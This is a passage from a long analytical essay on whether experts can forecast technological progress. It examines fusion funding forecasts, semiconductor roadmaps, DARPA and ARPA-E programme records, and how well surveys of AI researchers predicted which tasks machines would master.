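| 1978 | $303 million | $410 million | $325 million |
| 1984 | $413 million | $648 million | $303 million |
| 1990 | $613 million | $746 million | $173 million |
| 1996 | $571 million | $852 million | $108 million |

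From 1978 to 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29% of the cost of Logic III. Nobody had built a demonstration reactor by 2000.

Supporters of fusion can reasonably say that the forecast's condition was never met. ERDA forecast a reactor by 1998 if the programme received a particular budget, and Congress provided less than a third of the money. The planners also wrote that if the programme stayed at an arbitrary level of research, a practical fusion system "might never be built". That forecast best matches the funding that followed, and it has been correct so far.

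Skeptics have good arguments too. The expected date for a demonstration fusion reactor had already slipped once while budgets were rising. In 1974 the agency then in charge of fusion told Congress that one would not be possible before the late 1990s; it had earlier said the mid-1990s. Congress also paid for the next big machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. The Energy Research and Development Administration expected it to start running in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982. In the early 1980s Congress hoped that it would soon break even, producing as much fusion power as it took to heat the fuel, but according to Rowberg the key experiments kept being delayed. By 1999 the world's largest tokamaks had produced at most about 0.6 times the heating power, and a working reactor would need to produce more than ten times.

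The cuts may also have been partly a result of slow progress. Rowberg thinks Congress changed its attitude when it realised that a commercial plant was at least several decades away. If disappointing results contributed to the cuts, the lack of money doesn't fully excuse the forecast. Falling concern about energy supplies and pressure on the federal budget also contributed, and nobody has established how much each cause mattered.

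Other countries' spending further weakens the excuse. In 1976 the US accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in staff time. If it had also accounted for a third of spending from then on, the world would have spent about $13.6 billion by 1998, not far short of the cost of Logic III. The real share probably fell, since the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than the American one by 2000. The comparison is crude, because separate national programmes duplicate some work and no single programme could afford the later machines in ERDA's plan. But it suggests that Logic III was optimistic about the physics and engineering as well as the budget.

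It is therefore fairest to count the 1998 date as neither a hit nor a miss. But the steps that Congress did fund can be scored, and they came late.

### How to tell prediction from coordination

Fusion shows how a lack of effort can spoil a forecast. The chip roadmap, by contrast, may have created some of the effort that made its forecasts come true. If a roadmap leads an industry to double its effort, the industry may meet targets that were harder than its experts thought, and the roadmap's accuracy will then overstate their foresight.

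Roadmaps may help to cause progress by coordinating the companies involved in making chips. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals, masks and testing equipment at about the same time. A supplier has no customers if it is ready three years early and holds up everyone else if it is three years late. A shared date lets each company invest with some confidence that the others will be ready too. The roadmap was not binding, but ITRS's 2005 edition said there was some truth in calling it "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies had used it to measure their progress against one another's. The committee also described it as less a forecast than a way to show where research should focus. On this reading, the experts' skill lay in choosing targets that were worth pursuing and just about possible.

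The case for prediction is that chipmakers had quadrupled the capacity of memory chips about every three years since the mid-1970s, long before the first national roadmap in 1992. Anyone who extended that trend would have got much of the roadmap right without coordinating anybody. The pace did quicken in the late 1990s, after the roadmap began, but the committee attributed this to companies' efforts to stop chips from growing too large and expensive. If so, the roadmap's accuracy came mostly from extrapolating the trend, and little of it from the experts' knowledge of particular obstacles. Chipmakers could also have coordinated before 1992, since Moore's law was famous enough to serve as an informal target.

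The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* points out that extrapolation works less well when the forces behind a trend change. Models that predict falling costs from past production have the same weakness. For decades, smaller transistors made faster chips possible, until heat limited clock speeds. The roadmap included targets for both clock speed and transistor size, and their different outcomes show that publishing a target is not enough to make it come true.

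The planned move to 450-millimetre wafers is the closest thing to a test of whether coordination alone can cause progress. The 2012 date for the move came from an economic model, and the committee said it was less a forecast than a way to get the working groups to focus on the technical issues. If a shared date could bring about progress by itself, this one should have, but the move did not happen. This is only one case, though, and the move would have required manufacturers to replace a lot of expensive equipment.

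The old editions, which the committee made public, may offer better evidence. A researcher could record each target's colour and check whether the industry met it on time. If chipmakers met 90% of the yellow targets and 30% of the red ones, that would suggest the experts could tell easier problems from harder ones. But the same gap could appear if companies had invested in the yellow targets because those looked safe. If chipmakers met red and yellow targets equally often, either the colours meant little or the extra attention to the red ones had worked. The researcher would need to know how much money and staff time went into each target, and companies rarely publish such detailed figures.

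Sealed forecasts would be more conclusive. Before a committee published its next roadmap, some of its members could privately estimate the chance of meeting each target at several levels of funding. The committee could then leave a random subset of the targets out of the published version. If the industry met the published targets more often than the hidden ones, the difference would measure the effect of coordination. The experts' accuracy on the hidden targets would be a cleaner measure of foresight. However, an industry might be reluctant to hide useful targets from itself, and some of the information would leak because the people who wrote the targets would go back to work on them.

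Someone who only has to decide what to do may not need to know whether a roadmap predicts progress or helps to cause it. The National Academies chapter judges a forecast mainly by whether it leads to better decisions. A company making chemicals for chip factories could rely on the roadmap's dates whether they were accurate because of foresight or because everyone else relied on them too. The difference matters more to a researcher in a field that has no such roadmap, or has one with no money behind it. If the chip industry's accuracy came mostly from coordination, it is little evidence that experts in other fields can tell which problems will become tractable.

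## What do DARPA and ARPA-E programmes show about picking solvable problems?

Some funders specialise in problems too uncertain for an industry roadmap. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US military founded as ARPA in 1958. It pays companies and universities to attempt things that other funders consider too risky. The US Department of Energy has run a smaller agency on the same model, ARPA-E, since 2009. Both agencies let one person make most of the choices, so their results should be good evidence about individual judgment, but DARPA's record is very hard to score, and most of the usable numbers come from ARPA-E.

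### How the agencies choose

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes DARPA as having about 100 programme managers and an annual budget of about $3 billion. Managers come from universities, companies or elsewhere in government and leave after three to five years, so they have little reason to build up a record of safe choices. Each manager looks for a neglected technical area, designs a programme around it, picks the teams and checks their progress against technical milestones.

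DARPA managers justify a programme by answering eight questions devised by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* asks what the researchers are trying to do, in plain language; how people do it today and where current practice falls short; what is new in the approach and why it should succeed; who cares; what the risks are; how much it will cost; how long it will take; and what the mid-term and final "exams" are. Several of these questions call for a forecast of tractability, but none calls for a probability. Approved programmes therefore have a target and a date on record, but usually no record of how confident anybody was.

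DARPA and ARPA-E expect many of their projects to fail, so a low hit rate isn't evidence of either good or bad judgment. Suppose a manager backs 20 projects, each with a 5% chance of returning 100 times its cost. On average, one succeeds and the programme returns five times what it spent. Unless the manager stated probabilities beforehand, nobody can tell whether they expected the 19 failures or were badly overconfident.

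### The speech target that one system met

DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, had an unusually precise target. In 1971 a group of scientists led by Allen Newell proposed that within five years a computer should understand connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. It should handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words within a constrained task, misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences, and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. Almost nobody had experience with connected speech, and the group gave its own target only a moderate chance of success.

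Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in September 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, misunderstood 5% of sentences and needed about a tenth of the permitted computation. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, one of Harpy's developers, called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. Reddy was not a neutral judge, but the figures match the specification.

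The dispute is about how demanding the specification was. Harpy could recognise only requests to a document retrieval system that followed a fixed network of permitted word sequences. Newell's group had allowed an artificial grammar without saying how restrictive it could be. Hearsay-II, a sister system at Carnegie Mellon, misunderstood 16% of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one, using the same vocabulary. Other contractors attempted harder grammars and far exceeded the 10% error limit. The computing allowance was also generous. It assumed a machine hundreds of times faster than the one in Reddy's laboratory, on which Harpy took about a minute to process each second of speech.

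DARPA ended the programme and did not fund the follow-on that the researchers wanted. Heilmeier had already pressed DARPA's AI researchers to work on problems with a clear military use, and critics complained that the speech work had no such use. Harpy had met the test set for it, but there was no good answer to Heilmeier's question "Who cares?"

I would count the target as a hit, since Newell's group wrote it down in advance and left the grammar open. But we can infer little from that hit about the broader problem. Reliable dictation of ordinary speech took decades more, and the approach that eventually achieved it differed somewhat from that of Harpy, the winning system. An earlier Carnegie Mellon system, James Baker's Dragon, had represented speech with a Markov model, in which each sound depends on a hidden state that changes with certain probabilities. Harpy kept Dragon's network but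 dropped the transition probabilities. Speech researchers returned to Markov models in the 1980s and relied on them for some 30 years. A group judged only by the 1976 exam would have had little reason to prefer Dragon, which ran slowly and got about half of its test sentences wrong.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began a much larger effort, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, parallel computers and AI. Its planners promised the Army an autonomous land vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise pilots, and the Navy a battle management system. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the planners set many technical benchmarks with these applications in mind. One benchmark was for computers to understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000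 words in an office or 500 words in a noisy place.

The land vehicle, an eight-wheeled van full of computers, could follow a road at up to about 20 kilometres an hour by 1987, but it was far from ready to scout a battlefield alone, and DARPA soon ended the project. The pilot's associate worked in flight simulators but never entered service in a fighter. Battle management did best. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters used a prototype that tracked the readiness of ships and suggested replacements, but this fell far short of the general machine intelligence that the programme's publicity had led people to expect.

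The speech benchmark came closer to being met. By 1993 research systems could transcribe newspaper sentences read aloud, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words. However, they made many errors, often ran slower than real time, and did not interpret the meaning of the words.

Part of the difference arises because an application needs all its components to be ready at once. An autonomous vehicle needed vision, planning, software and fast portable computers. If each of four components has a 70% chance of being ready on time, and the chances are independent, there is only a 24% chance that all four will be. Planners who judge every component sensibly can therefore still be far too optimistic about the application. In 1990 and 1991 the US military scheduled transport for the Gulf War with DART, a planning tool that DARPA had helped to fund. DART was one of the most useful products, although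 it was not among the three promised applications.

### From no finishers to five

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with a race in March 2004, offering $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles set out, and the one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after about 7.4 miles. In October 2005 DARPA repeated the contest over a 132-mile course for $2 million. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit, and Stanford University won.

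Someone who judged tractability from the 2004 result would have concluded that the problem was almost untouched, since the best vehicle had covered about 5% of the course. But distance is a misleading measure when a single serious mistake ends the run. Suppose a vehicle makes such mistakes at random, once every m miles on average. Its chance of finishing a course of d miles is then:

P(finish) = e^(−d/m)

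With m at 7 miles, a vehicle has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of finishing 142 miles. Making it about 19 times more reliable, with m at 132 miles, gives it a 37% chance of finishing the 2005 course. Real mistakes are not random in this way, because a particular hill or gate may stop every vehicle with the same weakness. Still, the model shows how steady improvement can look like no progress on a pass-or-fail test and then like a sudden breakthrough.

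The first attempt was also a poor guide to what teams could achieve with more work. Many had been building for only about a year, and they learned from the failures. Repeated failure by experienced teams over several years would have been much stronger evidence that the problem was intractable.

It was just as easy to read too much into the 2005 success. In 2000 Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015, and the military fell far short. Driving a closed desert course, with a route supplied in advance and no pedestrians, was a much narrower problem than operating a combat vehicle without a crew.

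### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, is the closest of the four to alignment research. Its managers wanted machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions without losing much accuracy, so that users would understand the systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them well. Eleven teams worked on explanations for tasks such as classifying images and controlling simulated vehicles, and another group studied the psychology of explanation.

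David Gunning, who had started the programme, published a retrospective with three colleagues in 2021. They reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter. Reading an explanation also took mental effort, which could make performance worse. Different users needed different kinds of explanation, and the programme had found no universal solution.

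This is a candid account from people with an interest in the programme's reputation. But DARPA had set no pass mark comparable to the 10% error limit for speech, so the retrospective cannot show whether the programme succeeded. The teams produced many techniques, software tools and user studies, which is substantial progress by a loose standard, but the problem remained open if solving it means that users can reliably tell when to trust a powerful AI system. The technology also changed during the programme. The teams had planned around image classifiers and game-playing agents, but large language models soon became the systems people most wanted explained.

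### What ARPA-E's files show

Four hand-picked programmes can't give a success rate, but ARPA-E's records allow a more systematic check. Outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its impact, technical merit, team and management plan. A programme director then recommends which proposals to fund and is free to ignore the scores. Researchers can therefore compare the director's choices with the proposals that scored highest.

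Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. Directors gave some weight to reviewers' judgements of quality. Each extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, less than half the effect that strict ranking by score would have produced.

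Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those that reviewers disagreed about more. A one-point increase in the standard deviation of the scores was associated with a 14-percentage-point higher chance of selection, but this result is not statistically significant among proposals with at least three reviews. There is stronger evidence that directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and that a low rating from another reviewer did not deter them. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even after allowing for the score. This may be partly luck, because the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words.

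The study measured outcomes for 165 completed projects that had received $393 million. A ranking by average score would have rejected 55% of these projects. The next table compares the projects it would have rejected with the rest, after adjusting for the size of the award, the type of organisation and the technical programme. Market engagement includes private investment, a new company, a government partnership or a commercial product. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

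| Result by early 2016 | All 165 projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 points | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 points | −17 to +13 |

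Goldstein and Kearney found no clear difference in performance between low-scoring projects and the others. They conclude that the low-scoring projects performed equally well, but the ranges are wide enough to allow a sizeable difference in either direction. Projects that a ranking by lowest score would have rejected were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, which favours the harsh reviewers. However, that was one of 15 comparisons, and one or two such results by chance would not be surprising.

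Even if the two groups were equal, two explanations would be possible. Directors may have funded low-scoring proposals only when they saw a strength that the reviewers had missed, in which case both the directors and the reviewers had useful knowledge. Alternatively, neither the scores nor the directors' impressions may have predicted much, and any reasonable selection would have done as well. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved with the same money. ARPA-E could find out by funding a few borderline proposals at random.

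Comparisons with rejected applicants give only limited evidence of how well ARPA-E picks solvable problems. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, reports a National Academies finding that companies with an ARPA-E award later gained more patents and investment than rejected applicants. The agency may have picked better companies, or its money and endorsement may have made them better. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups*, also found that funded startups did better in business than rejected applicants, but detected no significant business advantage over other clean-technology startups. The funded startups had a strong lead in patenting over every comparison group.

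All of these measures are early and indirect. ARPA-E's goal is to transform the energy system, and a project can produce a paper and a patent without advancing that goal.

### Stopping early instead of choosing well

A funder who can't tell which projects will work can start more of them and stop the ones that go badly. Suppose each project costs $1 million a year for three years and has a 20% chance of success. A budget of $30 million pays for ten projects and yields two successes on average. Now suppose the funder reviews each project after the first year and stops half of the eventual failures but none of the eventual successes. The average cost per project falls to $2.2 million, so the same budget pays for nearly 14 projects and yields about 2.7 successes, even though the funder is no better at choosing projects at the start.

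The gain depends on the review being accurate. If it also stops a quarter of the projects that would have succeeded, the expected number of successes drops back to about 2.1. Early termination therefore replaces one forecast with another, which should be easier because the reviewers have a year of results. The 2004 desert race shows how such a review can go wrong, and any rule for abandoning an alignment agenda carries the same risk.

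ARPA-E's directors are legally required to recommend ending projects that fall short, and Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* describes how quickly they can do it. However, the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that only 25 of 440 completed projects, or 6%, had ended early. The average project was extended by six months and received an extra $200,000.

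Directors rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter. Red means the project has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. About a third of red projects improved to yellow or green by the next quarter, which is a reason not to stop a project at the first bad sign. The ratings are still informative, because a green project had only a 1% chance of being red a quarter later. But they also depend on the directors' own decisions. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, so a green rating may mean that the team met its original target or that the director replaced it with a more realistic one.

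Some evidence suggests that directors react to the right signals. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that they cut back were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Directors may have correctly identified the weaker projects, or the cuts themselves may have made early results less likely.

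### Why nobody knows DARPA's success rate

No systematic success rate for DARPA exists. Azoulay and colleagues (2018) attribute the lack of empirical studies to researchers' limited access to the agency's internal records. They knew of only two academic researchers who had been allowed into its archives, Roland and Shiman, who wrote a history of its Strategic Computing programme. DARPA commissioned that history, but in *Strategic Computing* (2002) Roland and Shiman recall that the contract was "fraught with difficulty" and ended before they had finished.

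Without a success rate, people judge DARPA by the internet and GPS. These are real achievements, but they are the best results from an unknown number of projects. If DARPA had employed 100 programme managers at a time for its first 60 years, each for about four years, they would have served about 1,500 terms. The true number is probably lower, since the agency was once smaller, but two successes would still be a tiny fraction of the total.

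DARPA's connection to the internet and GPS is also less direct than its reputation suggests. ARPA built the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, largely so that researchers could share scarce computers, and nobody approved it because of a forecast of the modern internet. The agency supported an early satellite navigation system and later helped to shrink GPS receivers, but an Air Force-led programme developed GPS itself. DARPA deserves credit for backing productive research areas early, which is a different skill from predicting what they will produce.

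DARPA's abandoned programmes are just as hard to interpret. In the 1970s it ended work on an X-ray laser, a long-range miniature drone and speech understanding. Other researchers eventually made all three kinds of technology work. Ending the programmes may still have been sensible, since managers had to decide whether each one would produce results soon enough to justify its next budget, and some of these technologies took decades.

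ARPA-E had produced no success comparable to DARPA's when Azoulay and colleagues wrote, but this is weak evidence against it. If one project in a thousand produces a breakthrough on that scale, a portfolio of 440 projects has a 64% chance of containing none.

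## Did AI researchers foresee which tasks machines would master?

AI researchers have left a clearer record than DARPA's programme managers, because hundreds of researchers gave dates and probabilities for the same list of tasks. The field's earliest forecasts were much cruder.

### The first forecasts

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month workshop at Dartmouth College. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought ten well-chosen people could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. "Significant advance" is too vague to score, but if they meant anything close to human ability, they were wrong by decades. They were also asking for money, which gave them a reason to sound hopeful.

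In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. None of this had clearly happened by 1968. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, 39 years after the prediction. An automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, in 1996, though the theorem's importance is debatable.

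In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. This suggests that many people were choosing a wait that sounded reasonable, since the expected wait should shrink as the date gets closer. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, but Katja Grace, who runs the surveys described below, later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. Their study is therefore a reason to distrust the dates people volunteer in public, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless.

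Researchers have answered surveys about progress in AI since the early 1970s, when Donald Michie ran one. He described it only very briefly, but Müller and Bostrom consider it of great historical interest in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). Most of these surveys asked only about human-level AI, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050.

### Thirty-two tasks

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI added questions whose answers could be checked much sooner. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. Each respondent considered four of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay or winning at the video game Angry Birds, so only about 24 to 52 people judged each task.

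The survey counted a task as feasible if a top lab with ample money could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. This definition is closer to tractability than those used in most of the technology forecasts discussed earlier, but it is harder to score because if no leading lab cares about Angry Birds, for example, the task may be feasible for years before anyone proves it.

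On average, the respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected two mathematics tasks to take the longest. They gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, within about 34 years, and of routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals within about 43.

### Two answers to the same question

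Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions are about the same curve of probability over time, so the answers should agree.

Researchers often did not foresee which tasks machines would master. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked some respondents to name years and others to name probabilities. For writing a school essay, the median answer from those who named years gave an even chance by 2023, while the median from those who named probabilities was only 25% by 2026 and did not reach 50% until 2036. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, calls the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts "mind-boggling" and singles out the essay, which he judges AI first managed in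 2023. But the forecast he uses comes only from the group that named years, and by his dating the other group's forecast was more than a decade too late.

The largest gap was between forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event, the arrival of human-level AI. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when machines could do all occupations better and more cheaply. When both versions of each question are combined, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing all tasks within 45 years and all occupations within 122. Among people who named probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

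Respondents' forecasts also varied with where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat humans at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted their answers. Many respondents seem to have had no settled view and produced a number when asked for one. Averaging the answers can cancel out some of that noise, but it can't remove a bias that the question creates.

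Question wording affected forecasts less for narrow tasks than for human-level AI. Patrick Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) found that, in a sample of ten tasks, naming probabilities led respondents to give later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

### Ten tasks done, about nine expected

Levermore, who worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked in February 2023 which of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved. Because the survey allowed a lab a year to build the system, he compared the results with the probabilities respondents had given for 5.5 years after the survey, using only the answers from people who had named years. He judged that AI had done ten tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and that the respondents had expected about nine.

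The forecasts got the overall pace about right. Levermore first calculated a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times closer.

Levermore then tested whether the respondents knew which tasks would come first. He shuffled their dates among the tasks, so that Angry Birds might get the date for writing a bestseller. This left their overall optimism unchanged but removed any information about the order. The score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the respondents could tell faster areas of AI from slower ones.

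Those two numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is, because Levermore shuffled the dates only once and got an unusually bad score. His method rounds each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which puts 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Ten of the 32 tasks had been done, so the average score over all possible shuffles is 0.27.

Two days after publishing, Levermore changed his mind about two tasks. He decided that AI had not yet beaten the best players of the strategy game Starcraft, but that it could explain its moves in computer games. He still counted ten tasks as achieved, but the Brier score rose to 0.21. The second change accounts for the whole difference. That task had a 10% forecast, so counting it as achieved raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, and dividing the extra 0.80 by 32 tasks gives 0.025.

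Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that AI had actually done, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but giving every task the respondents' average of 21% would have scored 0.22, which is hardly worse. Most of what the respondents got right was the general pace. The verdicts in Levermore's corrected table show that their ordering of the tasks added little.

| Chance of being feasible within 5.5 years | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
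|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

AI had done four of the eight tasks that researchers gave at least an even chance, and a quarter of the rest. That difference is in the direction they predicted, but it could be luck, since eight tasks picked at random would include four or more successes about 19% of the time.

Respondents' errors clustered by area of AI. AI had not done four tasks that respondents had given at least even odds. Three were games (Starcraft, Angry Birds, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice), and the fourth was a robotics task, folding laundry. AI did six tasks sooner than respondents expected, and five of them involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining game moves. Because respondents misjudged whole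 areas, the 32 tasks amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests of their judgment.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count the task of beating professional testers at all Atari games as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 57 of them. Levermore and Alexander both count it as not done. Adding it to Levermore's list would worsen the Brier score to 0.24. But Zhang and colleagues were stricter overall, counting only two of the tasks as achieved by January 2022, compared with 3.92 expected. The shortfall is within the range they would expect from chance.

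### After ten years

The survey's ten-year period ended in mid-2026, and nobody seems to have published a new scoring of all 32 tasks. The next table checks eight of them against the dates in the 2017 paper, which combine answers to both versions of the question.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019 | About a year early |
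| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Done by 2021, according to Alexander | About 3 years early |
| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2026 | GPT-4 could probably do it in 2023 | About 3 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025; the best human score was 90 | About 25 years early |
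| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals | 2060 | AI proved major theorems in 2026, often with human guidance | Partly met, over 30 years early |
| Beat the best Starcraft players half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 but did not reliably beat the best | Disputed |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Robots could fold clothes in 2024, but more slowly | At least 2 years late |
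| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | Humans still won in 2023 | At least 4 years late |

The verdict on the essay follows Levermore. He asked a history teacher to mark an essay by ChatGPT, and she gave it 5 out of 9. He later told a reader that ChatGPT had not met the standard but GPT-4 probably did. The theorems row is also a matter of judgment, because the task includes choosing what to prove. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewing her predictions decided, with some ambiguity, that she had been wrong to doubt that AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year.

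The largest errors among these eight tasks were about mathematics, which the respondents had expected machines to master last. A list limited to tasks that respondents gave an even chance of being achieved by 2026 would leave those errors out and make the 2016 survey look more accurate than it was. The eight tasks are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the survey's overall success rate.

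### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Three later surveys asked similar questions of a similar population. The table gives the years by which respondents, on average, thought each description of human-level AI had a 50% chance of being met.

| Survey | Respondents | Better than humans at every task | Better than humans at every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Not comparable |
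| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 figure uses an easier definition, under which machines need only do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues also reworded the questions on narrow tasks, from whether a lab could do them to whether someone had done them and made the result public. That should have pushed the dates later, but the dates for 13 of the 18 repeated tasks moved earlier. The Putnam date moved 29 years earlier, a large change in the right direction.

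The survey's respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the Atari benchmark by 2024, and Agent57 did so about six months after most of them had answered.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reused the original wording, including for tasks that AI had already done. Alexander had three judges decide which tasks those were. The median respondent expected AI to win at poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus did. The median forecast for grouping unfamiliar images and for writing simple Python code was 2025, although the judges decided that AI had done both in 2021.

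Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do, and so imagined a harder version. But Alexander points out that they did no better on tasks AI would soon achieve. The judges counted five more tasks that ChatGPT achieved when it came out a few months after the survey. Respondents had expected these to take four to ten years. Over the whole list, the correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

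The judges may have been too generous. One of the five tasks was to answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access, and the first version of ChatGPT often made facts up, so a respondent could reasonably have expected this task to take several more years. But Levermore counted the same five tasks as done when he assessed the 2016 survey. Rejecting them to defend the 2022 respondents would also cut his total from ten to five and make the 2016 respondents look too optimistic.

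Alexander explains the contrast between the two surveys by saying that people tend to predict the same number of years whenever they are asked, much as in the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected. If people always say a task is about six years away and it is solved in 2022, those asked in 2016 will look prescient and those asked in 2022 will look foolish. On this account, some of the 2016 survey's accuracy was luck. The data partly fit this explanation. In the six years between the surveys, the expected date for the typical task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept giving the same date.

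Forecasts changed much faster after ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the expected date for machines beating humans at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The survey had been widened from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues held similar views, so this does not explain the shift. Forecasts for the 32 individual tasks moved less, with 21 becoming earlier, 11 becoming later, and the average coming forward by one year. The published version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also compares 18 tasks with the 2016 survey. Researchers now expected 15 of them to take longer than they had in 2016, even though they expected human-level AI sooner.

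The wording of the question still affected forecasts more than a year of rapid progress did. In 2023, people asked to name years gave human-level AI an even chance within 17 years, while people asked to name probabilities gave it an even chance within 34. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a strong bias of this kind, although researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person they contacted.

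Mathematics remained the hardest area to judge. In 2023 the respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Clay Institute prize problem, within 27. The formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Clay Institute marked in November 2026, came three years after the survey. According to Mowshowitz, the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Anthropic's AI, Claude, for much of the work. The survey had specified that the AI receive no further human input, so a strict judge could still call the second task unmet.

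## Do specialists beat generalist forecasters and simple trend lines?

Specialists had no overall advantage in the largest test that compared them with generalists and a simple formula. The test covered AI, climate technology and several other subjects. It is better evidence than surveys of AI researchers, which can't show whether expertise helps people forecast because nobody outside the field answers the same questions.

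### The Persuasion Tournament

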